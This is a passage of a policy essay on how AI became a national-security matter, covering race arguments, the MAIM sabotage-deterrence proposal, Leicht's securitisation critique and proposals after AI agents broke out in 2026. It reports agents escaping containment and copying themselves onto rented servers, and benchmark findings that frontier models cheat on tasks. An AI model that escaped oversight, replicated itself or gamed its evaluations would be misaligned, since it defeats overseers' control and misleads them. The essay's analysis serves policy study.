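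Others thought the real disagreement was over how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, a technical question outside the scope of securitization theory. Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could do it if they had enough time, perhaps only months, in which case a lead would be very valuable. If the problem would take decades, a two-year lead is not much better than none, and an agreement to stop becomes far more attractive.

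Another critic accepted much of Aschenbrenner's forecast but thought he had written the essay to make its story come true. In the critic's view, the essay flattered readers by inviting them into a small circle of people who understood, and admirers had praised it online in what looked like a coordinated launch. Someone replied that there is nothing wrong with making such claims if they are true.

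### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman returned to the argument in December 2024 without relying on Sears's history. They granted the two assumptions behind a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argued that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, because a country would have to survive three dangers to win.

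The first is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A country could avoid an attack if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then the country would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be enormous and spies would look for them. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

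The next risk is loss of control. Only a very sudden jump in ability would give one country a decisive advantage, since others could keep up with gradual progress. Such a jump would also leave engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies. Aschenbrenner had warned that a company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. Katzke and Futerman pointed out that a few officials could do so too.

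They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, two states that hold back get 10 points each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to make an agreement attractive.

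The result depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning alone. If the prize is worth 12 points instead of 2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's picture of a free world that wins, makes AI safe and shares the benefits is close to this high-prize version. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think the prize is much smaller, and how convincing they are depends mostly on how likely one thinks loss of control is.

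Their case for inspection assumes that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They admit that this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have since argued that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

### Which predictions 2026 bears out

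Aschenbrenner was largely right about the first steps. He had named autonomous hacking as a demonstration that might frighten Washington, and Mythos came close to being one in April 2026. The NSA and the director of national intelligence gained formal roles in AI policy within six months. Aschenbrenner had put "voluntarily" in quotation marks, and the NSA's testing programme is arguably also voluntary only in name.

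The project itself had not appeared by early December. The leading companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic instead of recruiting it. Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028, so he may yet be right. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) questions whether the United States and China are in the race he described. China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and even allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which it probably would not do if it thought its survival depended on winning.

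The claim that an American lead would help make AI safe has held up less well. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to make superintelligence safe once it was ahead. President Trump has instead treated the lead as something to protect from safety rules. He gave that reason for calling off the first signing of the testing order, and in September, while playing down calls for a slowdown, he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Futerman had expected this. The main evidence on the other side is the request to pause work on breaking encryption, though fear of China was part of the reason for it.

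Futerman was also right that security handling would restrict public discussion, since the NSA's tests are classified and officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models. He was too pessimistic about ordinary safety work. After the break-outs, Congress debated liability and licensing in public, and the NSA signed public guidance on containing rogue agents. He also seems to have overestimated how much AI development depended on government alarm. Private companies built the models of 2026 without a state project to pay for them, which undermines his argument that a pause would be easy if nobody securitized AI.

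It is harder to judge whether the essay helped create what it predicted. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream, though people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Congress did not create the programme, and Mythos would have worried the NSA even without the essay.

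Events in 2026 gave some support to the reader who wanted to approach Republicans through security officials. An administration that had removed the word "safety" from its AI institute acted quickly once the subject was hacking. But Futerman's answer, that Republicans cared about other things too, has held up at least as well. Josh Hawley wanted courts to punish the companies, and Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored a bill to give a civilian department a shutdown power. Neither asked for a secret project, and both were responding to an accident that had already happened. Nobody in the 2024 debate could point to such an accident.

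## Safety researchers divided as AI policy moves into national security, 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner had wanted security agencies to help the United States build superintelligence first. Nine months after his essay, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, instead expected the agencies to stop any rival from using superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which had just won a defence contract.

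### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), was named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the proposal, if a state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would probably start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Because each state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished.

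Hendrycks and colleagues thought superintelligence was "inescapably" a matter for national security. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explained the reasoning in more detail. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argued that a nuclear power would have good reason to attack a project that might disarm it, because it could not rely on the project's promise of peaceful use. They thought the most likely route to such a threat was an "intelligence recursion", much like Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, which could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one or end with nobody in control. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so their security agencies would act.

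Nathan Sears had found that fear of a rival usually makes states race. MAIM depends on the same fear making them hold back.

Several critics doubted that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that intelligence agencies need little reason to watch foreign AI projects and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. That is probably true, but agencies that are watching could still misread what they see.

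Other critics said the threat of sabotage might not deter a racing state, which would lose only the project it would otherwise have to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection, and might push it towards less risky methods. They also argued that states would accept inspections only under such pressure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but doubts that it would last. As projects became better protected, covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working, leaving only the threat of missiles.

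MAIM is of little use once rogue agents have escaped. A threat to bomb a data centre can influence a government deciding whether to start a project, but it won't deter agents that have copied themselves onto rented servers, because they have no project to lose. An outbreak could also trigger the sabotage by mistake. OpenAI's managers did not understand for weeks what their own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would have had even less information.

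### Leicht's reply

Within about a week, Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* questioned the assumption that security agencies were bound to take charge. Leicht, a policy analyst who later joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does. He considers AI more securitized whenever control over it moves from civilian and commercial hands to national security ones, even if nobody declares a threat to survival.

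Leicht saw little sign of this in early 2025. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and it was not visibly hiring leading researchers or buying computing power on a large scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. In China, the Communist Party seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than like military contractors.

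Leicht thought commercial incentives would keep it that way. AI products earned money, so investors were already paying for better models, and competition kept American companies from growing complacent. The atomic bomb might never have been built without the government, but AI did not need its help, and a government takeover could drive investors away. He also thought general AI models were much less valuable to armed forces than to businesses, because military operations demand far more reliability than office work does.

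The politics looked just as unfavourable. Nationalizing AI would be expensive and would interfere heavily with private business, while the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted less spending and interference. Computers and the internet had stayed mostly in private hands despite their great strategic value. Leicht did not consider these barriers decisive and allowed that an external shock could overcome them.

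Leicht attributed the widespread treatment of securitization as certain to what people stood to gain from it. Large developers could use security requirements to keep out new competitors, and defence technology companies could win contracts for decades. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might want to make a strategic one safe. He suspected that others talked about a government takeover just as a way of saying that AI would be very important.

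Everyone else then adapted to the policy they expected. A month after Britain renamed its safety institute, Leicht wrote, "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Futerman had worried that Aschenbrenner's essay would persuade officials to start a race. In Leicht's account, securitization can happen without anyone being convinced it is right, as long as enough people expect it and shift their money and proposals to match.

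He listed five costs, and events since then allow a partial check on each.

| Cost that Leicht expected | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts, voters and outside groups lose influence, because officials can say that critics lack secret information | The NSA's tests are classified, and CAISI has published no new assessments of American models. Congress still debates AI in public |
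| The change is irreversible, because secrets, contracts and budgets create interests that defend them | Mixed. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks, but the NSA kept its testing role |
| Unequal access to AI makes conflict between states more likely | Foreign users lost two models overnight. No armed conflict has followed |
| The American AI industry suffers from weaker competition and less investment | Little sign so far. American companies still make the strongest models |
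| Military competition makes developers cut corners on safety | Mixed. Trump cited America's lead when he called off the first signing of the testing order, but officials also asked companies to pause work on breaking encryption |

The evidence on unequal access is weaker than it looks. RUSI's Louise Marie Hurel cites Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, as an example of countries turning away from American AI, but Chile's president announced the model in February 2026, four months before the export letter.

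### What Leicht got right and wrong

The barriers that Leicht described prevented a government takeover. Private investors still paid for the leading models, and opponents of regulation weakened the June order before Trump signed it. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws and gave the Defense Department only a consulting role. This suggests that the order was not meant to hand AI to the military.

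He underestimated how useful commercial models would be for attack and defence. The following year, he and a colleague wrote that when companies train models as software engineers, the models also gain advanced hacking skills. The market he had expected to keep AI civilian therefore produced the capability that alarmed the NSA. By June 2026 the Pentagon had also put AI models on its classified networks, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026).

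He also thought of securitization mainly as expensive measures, such as buying data centres or taking stakes in companies. But an export letter costs the government almost nothing. Officials could use one to control who used a model without owning or funding it, and the barriers he had identified did little to stop them.

It is hard to say whether the predictions helped bring this about. Mythos was the kind of external shock that Leicht had allowed for, and it would have worried officials regardless of what anyone had written in 2025. But by then several groups had proposals ready that assumed a large role for security agencies.

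### Did safety talk lower military standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk has helped AI companies and safety organizations weaken safety standards for military systems.

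Their model of good practice comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought engineers should calculate how likely a system is to kill people, and society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower target for designers. He worked this out during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition with a rival does not justify skipping this step.

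Once a limit exists, engineers write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system meets the limit in a particular use. In the strictest of four common categories, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term without the rigor it requires. Companies promise in their frameworks that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define that phrase precisely or state an acceptable probability. They also test general abilities, which reveals little about whether a model can reliably do a specific task, such as identifying a military target. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

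They think the arms race then gives a reason to use such systems anyway. A Pentagon task force set up to evaluate AI models ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the Navy's chief information officer had warned against using commercial models in operations. They also describe how Israeli forces in Gaza used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when choosing targets, despite the AI's known weakness in Arabic.

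Their account of the vocabulary is convincing, and it matters for contracts because a military buyer might assume that a company's "safety case" meets the standards the term normally implies. They have less evidence that talk of existential risk caused the lower standards. Armed forces have their own reasons to want new technology quickly, and Israel's automation of its targeting did not depend on a theory about superintelligence. The arms-race argument is a more plausible cause, but many of those most worried about extinction reject it.

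Safety researchers have a long record of opposing an AI race. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race would defeat its own purpose, and *Against racing to AGI* opposes one in its title. Hendrycks and colleagues presented AI as a security matter, but they wanted a risk tolerance near three in a million. If that is the chance of a disaster that kills everyone, the risk to each person is much smaller than Starr's upper limit for a single year.

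That reply answers the charge of laxity better than the charge of usurpation. Khlaaf and Myers West would still ask who gave three authors the right to choose the number. They could also ask how anyone would show that a model meets it, since nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control with anything near that precision.

The break-outs partly supported each side. Khlaaf and Myers West had dismissed claims about models acting autonomously against their developers' wishes as speculative, a position that is no longer tenable. But the test environments failed partly because of mundane faults that traditional safety engineers look for, such as an internet connection that someone had left open.

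### Working through the security agencies

After Mythos, several policy groups took it for granted that security agencies would have a role and tried to influence what it would be. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, wrote a plan for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank that works on AI risks. They divided the work roughly as follows:

- The NSA would help AI companies detect threats to their data centres, if the companies agreed.
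- The director of national intelligence would collect warnings about AI and link them to planned responses, such as stronger export controls.
- CAISI would get a legal basis and at least $84 million a year. It would test models for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research, including models that companies use only internally.
- If an incident passed a set level of severity, a new emergency council would call in outside experts whom the government had already vetted.

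This division of labour is sensible, and the emergency council would be useful in an outbreak. But a government can adopt the parts of a plan it likes and ignore the rest. The June order gave the NSA a larger role than Rosen and Covino had suggested but did not mention CAISI, which in December still had about an eighth of the funding they proposed.

*America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the order and called for vetted teams at the NSA, Cyber Command, the FBI and other agencies to get early access to models. It opposed wider access because this would make unreleased models easier to steal. Two months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the foundation filed a freedom-of-information request for the White House's secret testing framework. Senate Democrats had asked for a public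 framework two days earlier.

Senator Budd, whose June letter defended CAISI's right to publish, also wanted NSA involvement and openness. People who disagreed about regulation could therefore agree that the NSA's involvement did not require civilian testers to stay silent. They had not won that argument by December, at least for American models.

By July 2026 Leicht had become more worried about how unprepared civilian agencies were. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that intelligence agencies or the military could become an "easy fallback" if civilian agencies can't respond to the next alarm. They describe security agencies as biased towards secrecy and central control, and as inexperienced in regulating domestic industry. They propose starting with voluntary testing by CAISI and building up its staff before the next crisis.

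They also warn that if officials react harshly to whatever dangers they happen to hear about, a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may keep quiet. This matters even more for rogue agents, because the developer may be the only one who knows that one has escaped.

They predicted that security agencies would have little sympathy for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and would press for a clampdown if civilian officials had no way of testing them. That prediction looked shrewd three weeks later, when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relayed a *WIRED* report that the White House planned to extend its framework to open-weight models once they reached the frontier. The extension would close a gap in the scheme, though the tests would still be secret.

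### What "AI security" leaves out

Some safety advocates worried less about which agency took charge than about which risks it would look for. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that are faulty. It compared a policy concerned only with misuse to worrying about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the airplane.

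This warning proved more accurate for the United States than for Britain, whose renamed institute continued to study loss of control. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes the June order as "on its face" a cybersecurity measure. Even perfect protection against Chinese spies would not ensure that a company's model follows instructions.

The two concerns overlap more than the comparison with an airplane suggests. A network that stops a thief from copying a model's weights would also make it harder for the model to copy itself outside the network. Close monitoring and limited access help against both. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* goes further and treats a misaligned model like an employee who has access to secrets and might betray them. Its human examples include Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency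 who spied for Cuba.

Comparing a misaligned model to an insider threat may be the easiest way to interest a security agency in misalignment, because agencies already have staff and procedures for dealing with insiders. But those procedures rely heavily on background checks and the threat of prison, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. The comparison also doesn't show how to train a more trustworthy model.

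### After the July break-outs

Safety researchers who wrote in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure focused on the faults in the models. Toner (2026) called it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent one.

CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes the attack as a clear case of misalignment and shows that the underlying behaviour is common. METR had found that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their apparent successes on its hardest tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. CNAS is a national security think tank, but it mostly asked for civilian measures: mandatory incident reporting, $59 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, and assurances that companies could work together on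 alignment without breaking antitrust law.

IAPS returned to the subject with similar proposals in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. They found that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York, so OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report it to those states. They wanted the government to require safety cases before companies use AI in high-stakes settings, and to consider setting a minimum amount of computing power for defensive research. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably ask what risk threshold those safety cases had to meet.

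Both think tanks also proposed extending the June order to powerful models that companies use only internally. This would fill a gap, since OpenAI had never planned to release the research model that ran most of its agents. But unless officials also changed the order's tests, which measure hacking ability, the NSA would examine more models without anyone being required to check whether those models follow instructions.

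Other campaigners thought testing and reporting were not enough. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes one open letter that called for controls on the pace of AI development and another that defended open-weight models. A slowdown would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but an agency that wanted better hacking tools would have reason to resist it.

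### Three separate disputes

Someone can think security agencies will inevitably take a large role and still expect them to make matters worse, but people in this debate often argue as if a view on one question settled the others.

Governments probably cannot avoid all securitization of AI, but they can limit it. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects regardless of what anyone writes, but that does not justify letting the NSA decide which American models need scrutiny. Britain left model testing to a civilian institute, and the White House could have given CAISI a formal place in the June order. Leicht was therefore right that governments had a choice, though he misjudged how soon they would have to make it.

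The groups that tried to steer the process got some of what they wanted. By October the NSA had signed the joint guidance on rogue agents, but CAISI did not get the money or the freedom to publish about American models. There is no evidence that the groups' memos produced the guidance, and the break-outs would probably have prompted it anyway.

Evidence is scarcest on whether securitization makes misaligned AI less likely. Security agencies may well be good at containing models and catching those that escape, which would make outbreaks rarer and smaller. Preventing misalignment is a different task, which CNAS describes as an immature science that still needs new discoveries. MAIM could help indirectly if it delayed the most dangerous research long enough for scientists to make those discoveries. Secrecy would make them harder, because outside researchers need to see how models fail and already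 depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.
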